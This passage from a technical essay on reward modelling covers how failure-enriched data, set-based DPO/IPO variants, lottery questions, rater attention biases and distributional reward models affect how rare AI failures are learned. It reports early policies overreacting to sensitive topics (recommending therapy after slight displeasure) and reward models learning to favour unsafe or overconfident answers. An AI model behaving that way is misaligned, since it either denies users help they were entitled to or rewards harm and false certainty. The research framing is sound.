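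This need not distort the reward model. The Bradley-Terry model predicts which of two given answers a rater will choose, and that probability doesn't depend on how often the pair appears in the data. With unlimited labels, the fit minimises

Σ w(x, A, B) · KL( P(A ≻ B | x) ‖ σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)) ),

where w is the share of the dataset that a pair makes up. If some set of scores reproduces every choice probability, all the KL terms are zero at that solution, and changing the weights makes no difference. With limited data, enrichment even helps, because it gives more precise estimates for the failures. When the developer later trains the policy, the policy's own samples determine how much each failure counts.

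Enrichment does matter if no set of scores fits all the choices, because the fit is then a compromise and the weights on the pairs determine which ones it gets wrong. A dataset full of failures favours accuracy on failures, possibly making the fit less accurate on ordinary answers.

It also matters for a classifier that estimates how likely an answer is to be unsafe. If the dataset overstates the odds of failure by a factor of 1,240, an answer the classifier rates as 50% likely to be unsafe may have only a 0.08% chance of being unsafe in ordinary use. This correction assumes that the failures in the dataset resemble natural ones, which is doubtful when a red team provoked them.

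Selecting pairs by the raters' answers causes a different problem, because it can distort the fitted gap between two responses. Bai and colleagues dropped the comparisons with the weakest preference before converting the raters' graded preferences to binary labels. Suppose 60 of 100 raters choose A and 40 choose B, but 15 of those who chose A and 25 of those who chose B have only a weak preference. Dropping these weak preferences leaves 45 votes for A and 15 for B, which raises the fitted gap from 0.4 to 1.1.

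Enriched prompts can also affect the policy directly. Bai and colleagues reused their comparison prompts for reinforcement learning, so red-team prompts were far more common in training than in ordinary use. Early policies gave exaggerated responses to anything sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed even slight displeasure. Training on a larger fraction of helpfulness prompts partly fixed this.

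Bai and colleagues also blamed the instruction to choose the more harmful answer. Each conversation continued from that answer, so the data contained few examples of a thoughtful reply to a harmful request, such as one that explains the problem and tries to change the user's mind. As a result, the policy learned what to avoid but not what to do instead. They recommend asking raters for the best answer, although some raters had found it confusing to try to provoke harmful replies while choosing the least harmful one.

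### Sets of outputs

Some properties of a model can't be seen in any single output. *PopAlign* (Li, Singh and Grover, 2024) gives the example of an image generator asked for a picture of a doctor. A picture of either a man or a woman is a perfectly good answer, but only 6 of the 100 doctors generated were women. A rater has to see several images to notice the imbalance.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Optimization with Multi-Sample Comparisons*, adapt direct preference optimisation (DPO) and a close relative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), to labels on sets. Let

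h(y) = log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ),

which is positive if the policy π has become more likely than the reference policy π₀ to produce output y. Let h̄(G) be the average of h over the outputs in a set G, and let G⁺ and G⁻ be the preferred and rejected sets. The multi-sample version of DPO (mDPO) minimises

−log σ( β · [ h̄(G⁺) − h̄(G⁻) ] ),

and the multi-sample version of IPO (mIPO) minimises

( h̄(G⁺) − h̄(G⁻) − 1/(2τ) )².

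The constants β and τ control how far the policy moves from the reference. The mDPO loss always falls as the gap between the sets grows, while the mIPO loss is lowest when the gap is 1/(2τ). With one output in each set, the formulas reduce to ordinary DPO and IPO.

In practice, mIPO and mDPO estimate h̄ from k outputs per set. The square of a noisy average is too large on average, so mIPO subtracts the sample variance divided by k for each set, which makes its loss estimate unbiased. mDPO has no such simple correction, but its bias shrinks as k grows.

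Wang and colleagues tested the methods on three tasks:

- **Random numbers.** They asked Llama 3 8B, an open language model, for a random integer from a given range. The original model strongly favoured 7. About 3,000 pairs of sets served as training data, with evenly distributed numbers in the preferred sets and uneven ones in the rejected sets. On 100 test prompts, mIPO gave a more even distribution than IPO 95% of the time, and mDPO beat DPO 80% of the time.
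- **Story genres.** They used more than 8,000 fiction prompts. The preferred sets came from Llama 3 8B, with instructions to write in five different genres, and the rejected sets came from the older Llama 2 7B, with no genre specified. After training, they measured how far the mix of genres was from an even one, using KL divergence. With five stories per set, it was 0.142 for mDPO and 0.170 for DPO, and 0.050 for mIPO and 0.125 for IPO.
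- **Images of people at work.** They trained the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 40 occupations and tested it on 10 others. Each preferred set had six images, one for every combination of two genders and three races, while the rejected images came from the original generator. They measured diversity as 1 − Σ(nᵢ/N)², where nᵢ of the N images fall in category i. For gender, where the maximum is 0.5, the score rose from 0.110 to 0.283 with DPO and 0.353 with mDPO. For race, where the maximum is 0.667, it rose from 0.124 to 0.447 and 0.516.

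Wang and colleagues built the preferred sets in all of these tasks by rule rather than having people choose them, so the experiments show that training can use set labels but not that raters can supply them. In the story task, the preferred and rejected sets also came from different models, so the labels reflected other differences in the writing as well as variety.

The single-output methods also did surprisingly well. In the number task, IPO and DPO gave more even distributions than supervised fine-tuning on 98% and 99% of prompts. The formulas help explain why. Suppose 7 makes up 10% of the numbers in the preferred sets and 50% of those in the rejected sets. At the start of training, mDPO pushes the probability of 7 down in proportion to the difference between these shares. DPO has the same average effect if its pairs come from the same sets, because 7 appears more often as the rejected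 number than as the preferred one. This information comes from the rule that built the sets, since no rater would say that 7 is a worse random number than 4.

### Why a set needs its own score

Both losses average over the outputs in a set, and neither fits a separate score for the set as a whole. This is because the policy draws each output independently, so the probability of a set is the product of its outputs' probabilities, and the logarithm turns that product into a sum. Wang and colleagues divide the sum by the number of outputs so that larger sets don't count for more.

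As a result, the losses can't represent a preference for consistency, just as an average of single scores can't penalise variance. If raters prefer a set of two outputs that score 1 and 1 to a set that score 0 and 2, training can fit the label only by changing the scores of individual outputs. To learn the preference itself, a developer would need to score each set by how its outputs combine, such as by the mean minus a penalty for variance, or by the score of the worst output. Li and colleagues give a general formula for this kind of reward model but don't fit one. They train with an approximation that handles one image at a time.

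*Multi-Preference Optimization* (Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues, 2024) uses "set" in a much simpler sense. Responses can first be scored individually, and those above the mean for their prompt form the preferred set. Nobody judges the set as a whole, so the labels contain no more information about spread than the individual scores do.

Sets can also average out noise. Wang and colleagues always labelled answers from the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 as better than answers from the 8-billion-parameter version, although the smaller model sometimes gives the better answer. With these labels, training on sets beat training on single pairs. The advantage disappeared when the language model GPT-4o judged the answers directly. Wang and colleagues argue that as the sets grow, the set from the model with the higher mean becomes more likely to have the higher total.

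The sets would have to be very large to capture rare failures. In the two-model example, the steady model has the higher mean, but its set has the higher total only if the second model's set contains a failure. With five outputs per set, this happens 0.5% of the time, so a rater who knew every true score and added them up would prefer the second model in 99.5% of comparisons. The steady model would win half the comparisons only if each set had about 693 outputs.

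### People's judgments of sets and models

Li and colleagues asked people to compare sets of images, but only to evaluate the finished model. Three raters saw two sets of five images and chose which was more diverse and fair, and which had better image quality. They generally preferred the trained model's sets for fairness and found the quality about equal. For training, Li and colleagues built the preferred sets with prompts such as "female engineer", because the original generator produced no women in 100 images of engineers. Raters comparing random sets from that sample would have had no set with women to choose.

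Li and colleagues also suggest a way for people to build better sets, though they didn't try it because of the cost. A rater sees one image in a set replaced with a new sample and accepts the change if it makes the set fairer. Each decision is a pairwise preference between two sets that differ in one image, and such sets are much easier to compare than unrelated ones.

Whitfill and Slocum asked people to compare whole models. They point out that a rater might need weeks to decide between two real chatbots, so they used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts. For each prompt, raters chose the better answer and said how much they would pay for it. They then chose between the models. In 401 comparisons, training on the amounts favoured a model the rater liked at least as much as the alternative in 90% of cases, compared with 83% for training on the binary preferences.

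The difference was much larger in the 48 comparisons where the two methods disagreed, at 92% against 33%. These figures add up to more than 100% because both methods count as correct when the rater has no preference. Binary labels were good enough for most of these choices, but did badly when the strength of a preference mattered. Raters compared known answers to known prompts, so the experiment didn't test attitudes to random failures.

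A developer could test those attitudes by placing a failure in a set. Ten outputs that include one failure represent a lottery with a 10% chance of failure. But the smallest nonzero chance a set of n outputs can represent is 1/n, so a risk of 1 in 2,000 would take 2,000 outputs, and it would be easier to tell raters the probability.

### Described lotteries

A question that uses von Neumann and Morgenstern's method is called a standard gamble. In the two-model example, the rater would read the failure and a typical answer from each model, then choose between the steady model and a model that gives the better answer except for one failure in every N outputs. The rater's choice is still a pairwise preference label, but the options are now policies.

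The developer varies N to find the point where the rater has no preference. Suppose the rater refuses the lottery at 1 in 100, accepts it at 1 in 10,000, refuses at 1 in 1,000, accepts at 1 in 3,000 and can't decide at 1 in 2,000. With p = 1/2,000, the earlier formula for the loss, L = (1 − p) / p, gives 0.9995 / 0.0005 = 1,999, almost exactly the true value of 2,000.

If the developer knows only that the acceptable risk lies between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100,000, five well-chosen questions, answered consistently, narrow L to within a factor of about 1.3. A small mistake by the rater, such as confusing 1 in 1,900 with 1 in 2,100, changes the estimate by only about 10%.

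The questions are hard, however, because raters have to distinguish a chance of 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 3,000, and people often misjudge rare events. Raters also need to know how the failure would affect the person who receives it, which may take medical or legal knowledge. They have to weigh the small benefit carefully too, because if they value the better answer half as much, they will accept only half the risk, and the estimate of L will double.

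The question must also specify how many outputs the rater is choosing for. A failure rate of 1 in 2,000 means a 0.05% chance of failure on one output, but a 39% chance of at least one failure in 1,000 outputs. A rater who would accept the lottery once might refuse to use the model every day.

Some raters may reject the lottery at any risk above zero, perhaps because the failure could kill someone. No finite L describes these raters. They violate the continuity axiom, which Whitfill and Slocum list among the assumptions behind expected utility. The axiom requires raters to accept some small enough chance of the worst outcome in exchange for a better one.

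Even a clear answer may reflect both the severity of the failure and the rater's attitude to risk. A rater who thinks L is 1,000 but treats a 1 in 2,000 chance as if it were twice as large will give the same answer as one who thinks L is 2,000. The developer can check for this by raising the benefit. Suppose the rater is indifferent between getting the ordinary better answer for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of an excellent answer and a 90% chance of a steady one. The excellent answer is then worth 10. If L is 2,000, the rater should accept a failure rate of up to 1 in 201 to get excellent answers. If L is 1,000 and the rater exaggerates only very small chances, the limit will be about 1 in 101.

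To choose between these two models, the developer doesn't need to distinguish how severe raters think the failure is from their attitude to risk. Raters who accept at most one failure in 2,000 outputs will reject a model that fails once in 1,000, whatever their reasons. But raters are told a failure rate in the question, so the developer must measure the actual rate separately.

Asking how much raters would pay avoids probabilities. If the ordinary improvement is worth 10 cents, avoiding the failure should be worth $200. Whitfill and Slocum's raters said that giving an amount took only 6% to 10% longer than a binary choice. But after adjusting for differences between raters, Whitfill and Slocum found that very large amounts were rarer than a logistic distribution would predict. The data may have contained few serious failures, or raters may have been reluctant to name sums hundreds of times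 larger than usual. Whitfill and Slocum suggest lottery choices for future work.

| What raters compare | Severity of failures | Frequency of failures | Spread that people accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random samples | Little, because failures seldom appear | Only if someone also marks each failure | Nothing |
| Collected failures | Order, plus gaps if raters' mistakes follow a known curve | Nothing, because the collection method sets the share | Nothing |
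| Sets of n random outputs | Little, unless failures are common | Only roughly, and only for failures common enough to appear in a set | Preferences about variation visible within a set, if the set has its own score |
| Described lotteries | Size relative to an ordinary improvement, if raters follow expected utility | Nothing, because the question states the rate | The failure rate people accept for a given benefit |

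## How raters notice and weigh features

A failure can lower an answer's score only if raters notice it and give it enough weight. A chatbot's refusal of a reasonable request is obvious from the first line. A wrong drug dose in the middle of a fluent, well-organised answer is far more dangerous but easier to overlook. If raters reject the refusal more reliably than the wrong dose, the reward model will learn to penalise the refusal more.

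### Which features predict a choice

Raters seldom write down why they chose an answer, so researchers have to infer the reasons from the answers. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) convert each answer into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning. They subtract one embedding in each pair from the other and train a sparse autoencoder on the differences. This is a small neural network that must rebuild each difference from a few learned features, so the features come to represent common ways that paired answers differ. The network learns 32 features for each dataset, and about four are active for a typical pair.

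A language model then reads five pairs in which a feature is strongly active and describes what separates the answers, for example "uses emojis". Movva and colleagues keep the description only if it also fits a sample of 300 other pairs. Finally, they estimate how well the feature predicts raters' choices, using

P(A ≻ B) = σ(α + β·z + γ·ℓ),

where z is the feature's value, ℓ is the difference in word count, and α, β and γ are fitted constants. Including ℓ separates the feature from a general taste for longer answers. Even so, β shows only that raters tend to choose answers with the feature, not that the feature was their reason.

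Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets: HH-RLHF, PKU-SafeRLHF, votes from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), Reddit users' votes on comments, the preference data for the open model Tulu 3, and two sets of conversations about people's values, PRISM and Community Alignment. They removed questions with objectively correct answers. On average, the features achieved 67% of a reward model's improvement over chance in predicting choices. The figure was 93% for LMArena but only 30% for HH-RLHF, where choices depend more on things a short list of features misses.

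The table shows how some features change an answer's win rate, the predicted chance that raters choose it, after the adjustment for length.

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Engages with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Fulfils a harmful request | −34 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Gives a brief reply without explanation | −28 |
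| Community Alignment | Uses prose instead of lists | −48 |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |

In HH-RLHF, helping with a violent or illegal request lowers an answer's chance of being preferred no more than dodging a question does. In PKU-SafeRLHF, fulfilling a harmful request lowers it only a little more than being brief does. These are averages, and the worst answers probably lose more often. HH-RLHF also mixes comparisons for helpfulness with comparisons for harmlessness, so opposite preferences may partly cancel out. But raters clearly don't weigh features by harm alone. A 34-point drop, from 67% to 33%, corresponds to a Bradley-Terry gap of about 0.7, less than the gap of 1 between an ordinary answer from the second model and a steady answer.

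### Votes for unsafe answers

Refusal has the largest effect of any feature in the LMArena data. When Movva and colleagues read the pairs where this feature was strongest, they found correct refusals of toxic requests, often paired with an answer that contained unsafe content. Users overwhelmingly chose the unsafe answer. Users also voted against answers that avoided sexual descriptions, even when neither answer was a refusal.

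These users noticed the harm, but they had asked for the content and preferred the chatbot that supplied it. Raters for HH-RLHF tended to choose the refusal. A label records what one person wanted in one setting, and someone who wants an unsafe answer has no reason to rate it lower for harm to others.

Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest. They trained small reward models on the original and altered data and tested them on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models. Accuracy on its safety questions rose from 8.9% with the original data to 46.2% with the altered data, with no loss on other subjects. Guessing would score 25%, so training on the original labels had made the reward model prefer unsafe answers.

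Relabelling worked here because the problem was common enough to have its own feature. With 32 features and about four active per pair, the average feature is active in about one pair in eight. A failure that occurs once in 1,000 outputs is unlikely to get its own feature, so a developer would need another way to find the faulty labels.

### Errors in fluent text

Factual errors are harder to see than refusals. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, asked one group of crowdworkers to mark ten kinds of error in 900 outputs, and another group to rate the same outputs from 1 to 5 for overall quality. Refusals lowered the overall score most. Factual errors and misstatements of information from the request lowered it much less. Several kinds of error, including harmful content, had no weight in the overall score, but each occurred in less than 1% of outputs.

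The zero weight for harmful content is weak evidence about what raters care about. Hosking and colleagues used lasso regression, which sets small effects to exactly zero. In the usual form of lasso, with their penalty of 0.01, an error that occurs in a fraction p of outputs, independently of other errors, gets no weight unless it lowers the score by more than

0.01 / (p(1 − p)).

The threshold is about 2 points at p = 0.5%, but it rises to about 10 points at p = 0.1%, which is more than a scale from 1 to 5 allows. The regression would therefore miss a one-in-a-thousand failure even if every rater gave it the lowest score.

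In another experiment, Hosking and colleagues used hidden instructions to make answers more or less assertive. They compared the crowdworkers' marks with their own careful checks of 300 examples. The crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and more of them in assertive answers. In cautious answers they reported more factual errors than usual, although the careful checks found fewer. Assertiveness also correlated with overall quality scores (0.68), so training on such scores could make a model sound more certain without making it more accurate.

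The models in these experiments are now old, but later work suggests the same thing. The penalty for uncertainty in HH-RLHF rewards a model for sounding confident even when it shouldn't. Even trained professionals may miss the errors. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment in which Biro and colleagues planted errors in AI-drafted messages to patients. The physicians reviewing the messages caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors.

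### When failures are rare

Raters may miss a larger share of failures when failures are rare. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed that people searching images often overlook a rare target, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, untrained observers can miss 40% or more of targets that appear in 10% of images or fewer.

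Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalysed an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and non-cancerous. One group sorted 12 blocks of 80 images in which 10% of the cells were cancerous. The students knew the proportion but got no feedback. On average, they missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells.

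Majority votes of seven students missed even more. If each rater is right with probability p, independently of the others, the majority of three is right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p),

which is lower than p whenever p is below one half. If reviewers caught 30% of errors each, as the physicians roughly did, a majority of three would catch only 22%.

Some kinds of failure are much rarer than failures in general. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A rater who often sees insults may still miss a rare answer that gives a lethal dose.

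This evidence comes from visual tasks, including brief views of road hazards in Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022), *Taking prevalence effects on the road*, and applies to raters of AI outputs only by analogy. A rater comparing two answers has to choose one in any case, and a correct dose in one answer may draw attention to a wrong dose in the other. If the effect does carry over, deliberately collecting failures has an extra advantage, because raters who see them often will be looking for them. But those raters may also see failures that aren't there. When 90% of the cells were cancerous, the students wrongly called more than half of the non-cancerous cells cancerous.

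### Experienced and described risks

A person choosing between two chatbots can learn about their failures by trying them out or by reading their stated failure rates. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, found that people can make very different choices depending on whether they learn from experience or from a description.

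In one experiment, 100 students chose between pairs of gambles. Half read the outcomes and probabilities, while the other half clicked on two unlabelled buttons to draw sample outcomes, as often as they liked, before making a choice for real money. In one problem, the students could lose 3 points for certain or take a 10% chance of losing 32 points. Of those who read the description, 36% took the gamble, compared with 72% of those who drew samples. Across the six problems, the groups differed by an average of 36 percentage points, always in the direction expected if people underweight rare outcomes that they learn about from experience.

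The students drew a median of 15 samples per problem, and 78% of them saw the rare outcome less often than expected from its probability. Fox and Hadar (2006), in *"Decisions from experience" = sampling error + prospect theory*, argue that this undersampling explains almost the whole effect. In their own experiment, 46 students estimated the probabilities after sampling, and the estimates closely matched what they had seen. Their choices also usually fitted prospect theory, the standard account in which people overweight small probabilities, when Fox and Hadar applied it to the students' estimates instead of the true probabilities.

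A larger dataset supports a smaller estimate of the gap between choices from description and choices from experience. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) combined more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people. The gap averaged 9.7 percentage points, rising to about 20 when one option was certain and the other risky. Small samples were the largest cause but not the only one, since a gap remained when experimenters nearly eliminated sampling error.

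The choice between the steady model and the second model is also a choice between a certain option and a risky one. The second model fails once in 1,000 outputs, so someone who draws 15 outputs from it has only a 1.5% chance of seeing the failure and will probably prefer it. Someone who reads the failure rate may give that risk too much weight. Lottery questions could therefore exaggerate a failure's severity, while trial use could hide the failure completely. These experiments used gambles for money, so applying them to chatbots is again an analogy. They are also more relevant to choices between models than to ordinary labels, because a rater who compares two outputs doesn't have to judge how often either kind occurs.

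### The pull of striking differences

Salience theory offers a reason why people might overweight a failure that they do see. The economists Pedro Bordalo, Nicola Gennaioli and Andrei Shleifer proposed it in 2012 for choices between gambles. They assume that attention goes to the outcomes where the options differ most strikingly. One measure of how striking a difference is between payoffs x and y is

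s(x, y) = |x − y| / (|x| + |y| + θ),

where θ is a small positive number. A difference of 1 stands out more between 1 and 2 than between 101 and 102. The person ranks the possible outcomes by this measure, multiplies the probability of the most striking one by δ, the next by δ² and so on, and rescales the results to add up to 1. The constant δ lies between 0 and 1, and a lower value means that striking outcomes dominate more.

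In the two-model example, the failure is more striking than the ordinary improvement, since 2,000 / (2,000 + θ) is greater than 1 / (1 + θ). Under salience theory, a person therefore rejects the second model when its failure score is below −999δ, or about −699 if δ is 0.7, instead of −999, the threshold for the mean. If the failure scored −800, this person would reject the second model even though its average score would be higher than the steady model's.

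The theory assumes that people know the payoffs, so it can't describe a rater who doesn't realise that a dose is wrong. Applying it to raters of AI outputs is also an analogy. Refusals and formatting have strong effects, which fits the idea that conspicuous features get extra weight, but users may simply care a lot about both.

### Opposite errors in the learned scores

If raters overreact to obvious flaws and miss hidden ones, the learned scores can rank a minor failure as worse than a serious one. Suppose a steady answer has a true score of 0, an unnecessary refusal −1, and a wrong drug dose −2,000. Under the Bradley-Terry model, raters who judged by the true scores would prefer the steady answer to the refusal 73.1% of the time. If the refusal annoys them so much that they reject it 99% of the time, its learned score will be −4.6. The order reverses if raters miss the wrong dose often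 enough that its learned score stays above −4.6.

Raters who spot the wrong dose always reject the answer. The rest judge it as they would an ordinary answer from the second model, so they prefer it to a steady answer 73.1% of the time. If a fraction d of raters spot the error, the answer beats a steady one with probability (1 − d) × 0.731, and its learned score is the log-odds of that probability.

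| Raters who spot the wrong dose | How often the wrong dose wins | Learned score |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 51.2% | +0.05 |
| 50% | 36.6% | −0.55 |
| 90% | 7.3% | −2.5 |
| 99% | 0.7% | −4.9 |

If raters spot the wrong dose 30% of the time, roughly the physicians' detection rate, the reward model scores the dangerous answer slightly higher than the steady one. Raters would have to spot the wrong dose more than 98.6% of the time for it to score below the refusal.

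The reversal matters even more to a developer who uses CVaR. If refusals have the lowest learned scores, they will fill the worst 1% of outputs, which may not include the wrong dose, and training will mainly discourage the policy from refusing.

### Experts and combined judgments

Developers could hire experts, though the physicians' results suggest that experts don't always check carefully. Developers could also change how they combine judgments. If three reviewers each caught 30% of errors independently, at least one of them would catch a given error 66% of the time, while a majority would catch it 22% of the time.

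This would produce many false alarms. If each of the three reviewers wrongly flagged 5% of sound answers, at least one of them would flag about 14%. With one failure in 1,000 outputs, only about one flagged answer in 200 would be a real failure, so somebody would have to check the flagged answers thoroughly before using them as labels. Real reviewers also tend to miss the same errors, which would reduce the benefit of having three.

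A checklist might help reviewers, but tests on language models that act as judges give some reason for doubt. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* describes attempts to make such judges notice omissions in AI-written clinical notes by changing what they checked, how they answered, how many votes they cast and how the prompt was worded, and by letting an optimiser rewrite the prompt. Each change shifted the balance between misses and false alarms, but none made the judges reliable enough to use on single notes. People may respond differently, because Biro's physicians caught omissions about as often as other errors, whereas the language models had particular trouble with them.

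### Separate questions and severity scales

Even when raters judge each quality separately, as they did for *BeaverTails*, their answers may influence one another. Hosking and colleagues showed crowdworkers some outputs that answered a different prompt from the one on the screen. The crowdworkers rightly marked these as less relevant. They also marked them as less factual and more self-contradictory, though neither quality depended on the prompt. The researchers suspect that people form a quick impression of the whole answer, which affects how they judge each part.

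On a severity scale, raters score how bad a failure is. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined how consistently people use numerical scales. In PRISM, one person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, where people rate the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100, one rater gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded request for much the same thing.

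Such extreme cases are unusual, but smaller contradictions are common. For three pairs of PluriHarms prompts with equivalent meanings, the same rater's two scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. For four pairs in which one prompt was more harmful, raters scored the milder prompt more than 15 points higher in 7.9% of cases.

The errors also tend to go in one direction, with the less consistent half of the raters giving harm scores about 13 points lower on average. Adding more raters of the same kind wouldn't remove this bias. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed highly inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. However, a rater who gives almost everything 100 will look consistent even if they aren't reading carefully, which may account for part of the pattern. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing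 inconsistent raters would improve a reward model.

A scale from 0 to 100 also limits how severe a failure can appear. If an ordinary improvement is worth one point, a failure can count for at most 100 times as much, but the failure in the two-model example should count for 2,000 times as much.

### Feedback on planted failures

Developers can also plant failures among ordinary outputs and tell raters whether they caught them. Research on searching for rare targets gives this remedy some support. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven changes, including slower responses and searching in pairs, and only one improved the detection of rare targets. They interrupted long runs in which targets were rare with short bursts in which targets were frequent, and gave feedback during the bursts, though false alarms also increased.

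Epping and colleagues tested a similar idea on a platform where people label medical images. Images of cancerous cells made up 20% of the unlabelled images in every condition, and either 20% or 50% of the images that came with feedback. Some people answered yes or no, while others gave a probability. Both the 50% feedback and the probability answers led people to miss fewer cancerous cells. Epping and colleagues then used images with known answers to correct the probabilities, since people systematically underestimated the chance of cancer. Image classifiers trained on the corrected labels detected rare cells better and gave more accurate probabilities.

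A developer could do much the same with AI outputs by planting wrong doses in otherwise sound answers and asking raters how likely each answer is to contain a serious error. The developer could then estimate how many real errors raters miss, provided the planted ones are about as hard to spot. This correction works only for questions with known answers, such as whether a dose is wrong, which a pharmacist can confirm. It can't correct raters' judgments of how many unnecessary refusals would be as bad as one wrong dose, because that question has no known answer.

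## Fitting a reward model that predicts a distribution

An ordinary reward model gives each output a single number, so an output that every rater finds mediocre can get the same score as one that half of them love and half of them hate. A distributional reward model predicts several possible scores for an output, each with a probability, so developers can look at the low end as well as the average. Whether that low end is related to a policy's rare failures depends on what the predicted spread measures.

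### Two sources of variance

Suppose a policy answers a prompt with a random output Y, and a random rater gives that output a score U. The variance of the score has two parts:

Var(U) = E[ Var(U | Y) ] + Var( E[U | Y] ).

The first part is rater disagreement, averaged over the outputs. The second is policy spread, the variance of the outputs' mean scores. If a chatbot always gave the same answer about the gold and silver necklaces, and half the raters scored that answer 3 and the other half −1, the variance would be 4, all from disagreement. If every rater gave the second model's outputs their true scores, the variance would be about 4,000, all from policy spread.

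Distributional preference learning, Gaussian reward models with quality thresholds, and quantile reward models all try to estimate the disagreement about a given output. They also give each output a mean score, but policy spread depends on how often the policy produces each output, which none of these methods takes as an input. Ensembles of reward models, which developers fit to estimate reward uncertainty, measure neither disagreement nor policy spread.

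### Hidden context and the Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the rater's identity, the instructions they were following, or a lapse of attention.

In their example, a chatbot advises high school students on college admissions, and its developer asks users whether they want to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users come from richer families and lose 1 point from the distraction, while the other 20% gain 50 points. Mentioning the grant gains users 9.2 points on average, but 80% of the labels will favour leaving it out. The reward model is trained without information about who gave each label, so it learns to score answers lower when they mention the grant.

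To analyse such cases, Siththaranjan and colleagues write u(A, z) for the score of output A in hidden context z. A rater in context z chooses the output with the higher score, and picks at random if the scores are equal. The probability p(A, B) that a random rater prefers A to B is therefore the share of contexts in which A scores higher, plus half the share in which they tie. The Borda count of A, named after a voting rule, is its average probability of winning against all the outputs in a set of N:

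BC(A) = (1/N) Σ_C p(A, C).

They prove that a Bradley-Terry fit ranks outputs by their Borda counts if every pair is equally common in the data. At the best fit, the score r(A) of each output satisfies

λ r(A) + Σ_C σ( r(A) − r(C) ) = Σ_C p(A, C),

where λ is the strength of a small penalty that keeps the scores finite. Both sums include A itself, which adds ½ to each side. The right-hand side is N times the Borda count. The left-hand side is the same increasing function of the score for every output, so an output with a higher Borda count must have a higher score.

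A Borda count gives little weight to extreme scores. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that it can also be written as

BC(A) = E_z[ F_z( u(A, z) ) ],

where F_z(u) is the share of outputs that score below u in context z, counting ties as half. This share always lies between 0 and 1. A rater who would be killed by an answer can do no more than rank it last, and so can a rater who finds it slightly worse than the others.

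This creates a kind of tail risk within a single output. Suppose a piece of medical advice is worth 1 point to 999 users in every 1,000 but −2,000 points to the remaining user, who has a rare allergy. Its mean score is −1.001, yet it would beat a steady answer in 99.9% of comparisons if each user labelled it according to their own interests. The labels would be the same if the allergic user lost only 1 point.

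The ranking can go wrong even when the majority is right about every pair, as in this example from the paper:

| Output | Scores | Mean score | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 for 60% of raters, 0 for the rest | 6.0 | 0.57 |
| B | 3 for 90% of raters, 1 for the rest | 2.8 | 0.60 |
| C | 2 for all raters | 2.0 | 0.33 |

Most raters prefer A to B, A to C and B to C, which matches the order of the means. But B beats C 90% of the time and A beats C only 60%, so the Bradley-Terry fit ranks B first.

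Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that it could be dangerous to let the people with the most extreme preferences decide, so ignoring extreme scores isn't always a mistake. But under the Borda count, raters may gain influence by misreporting their preferences, for example by ranking a strong rival to their favourite last.

### Why comparisons cannot recover the mean

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, in general, no fitting method can recover mean scores from pairwise preference labels. Their proof uses two outputs, A and B. Everyone scores A at 0. In one case, half the raters score B at 3 and the other half at −1, so its mean is 1. In another case, half score B at 1 and the other half at −3, so its mean is −1. Raters choose B half the time in both cases, so any method that uses only these choices must rank the outputs the same way in both, and that ranking will be wrong in at least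 one.

The Bradley-Terry fit does rank outputs by their means when the hidden context shifts each output's score by an independent draw from the same distribution, except for some unusual distributions. This condition requires raters to disagree roughly equally about every output, which rules out the cases that matter most for a distributional model.

Direct ratings avoid the problem in principle. If raters scored each output, ordinary least-squares regression would converge to the mean score, whatever the hidden context. But the scores would also reflect inconsistencies in how people use numerical scales.

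### Distributional preference learning

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose training the reward model to predict a distribution for u(A, z) as z varies. They still use pairwise labels, but they change the formula that turns predictions into choice probabilities.

Their mean-and-variance model predicts a normal distribution for each output, with mean μ and standard deviation s. If a rater prefers A to B, the loss is

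−log Φ( (μ(A) − μ(B)) / √( s(A)² + s(B)² ) ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. A split vote can now come from a small difference in means or from large standard deviations.

Their categorical model predicts probabilities for ten evenly spaced scores, u₁ to u₁₀, between 0 and 1. Its loss is

−log Σᵢ Σⱼ P(uᵢ | A) · P(uⱼ | B) · w(i, j),

where w is 1 if uᵢ is greater than uⱼ, ½ if they are equal and 0 otherwise. The double sum is the probability that a score drawn for A beats a score drawn for B. This form can represent an output with two separate groups of admirers and critics, which a normal distribution can't.

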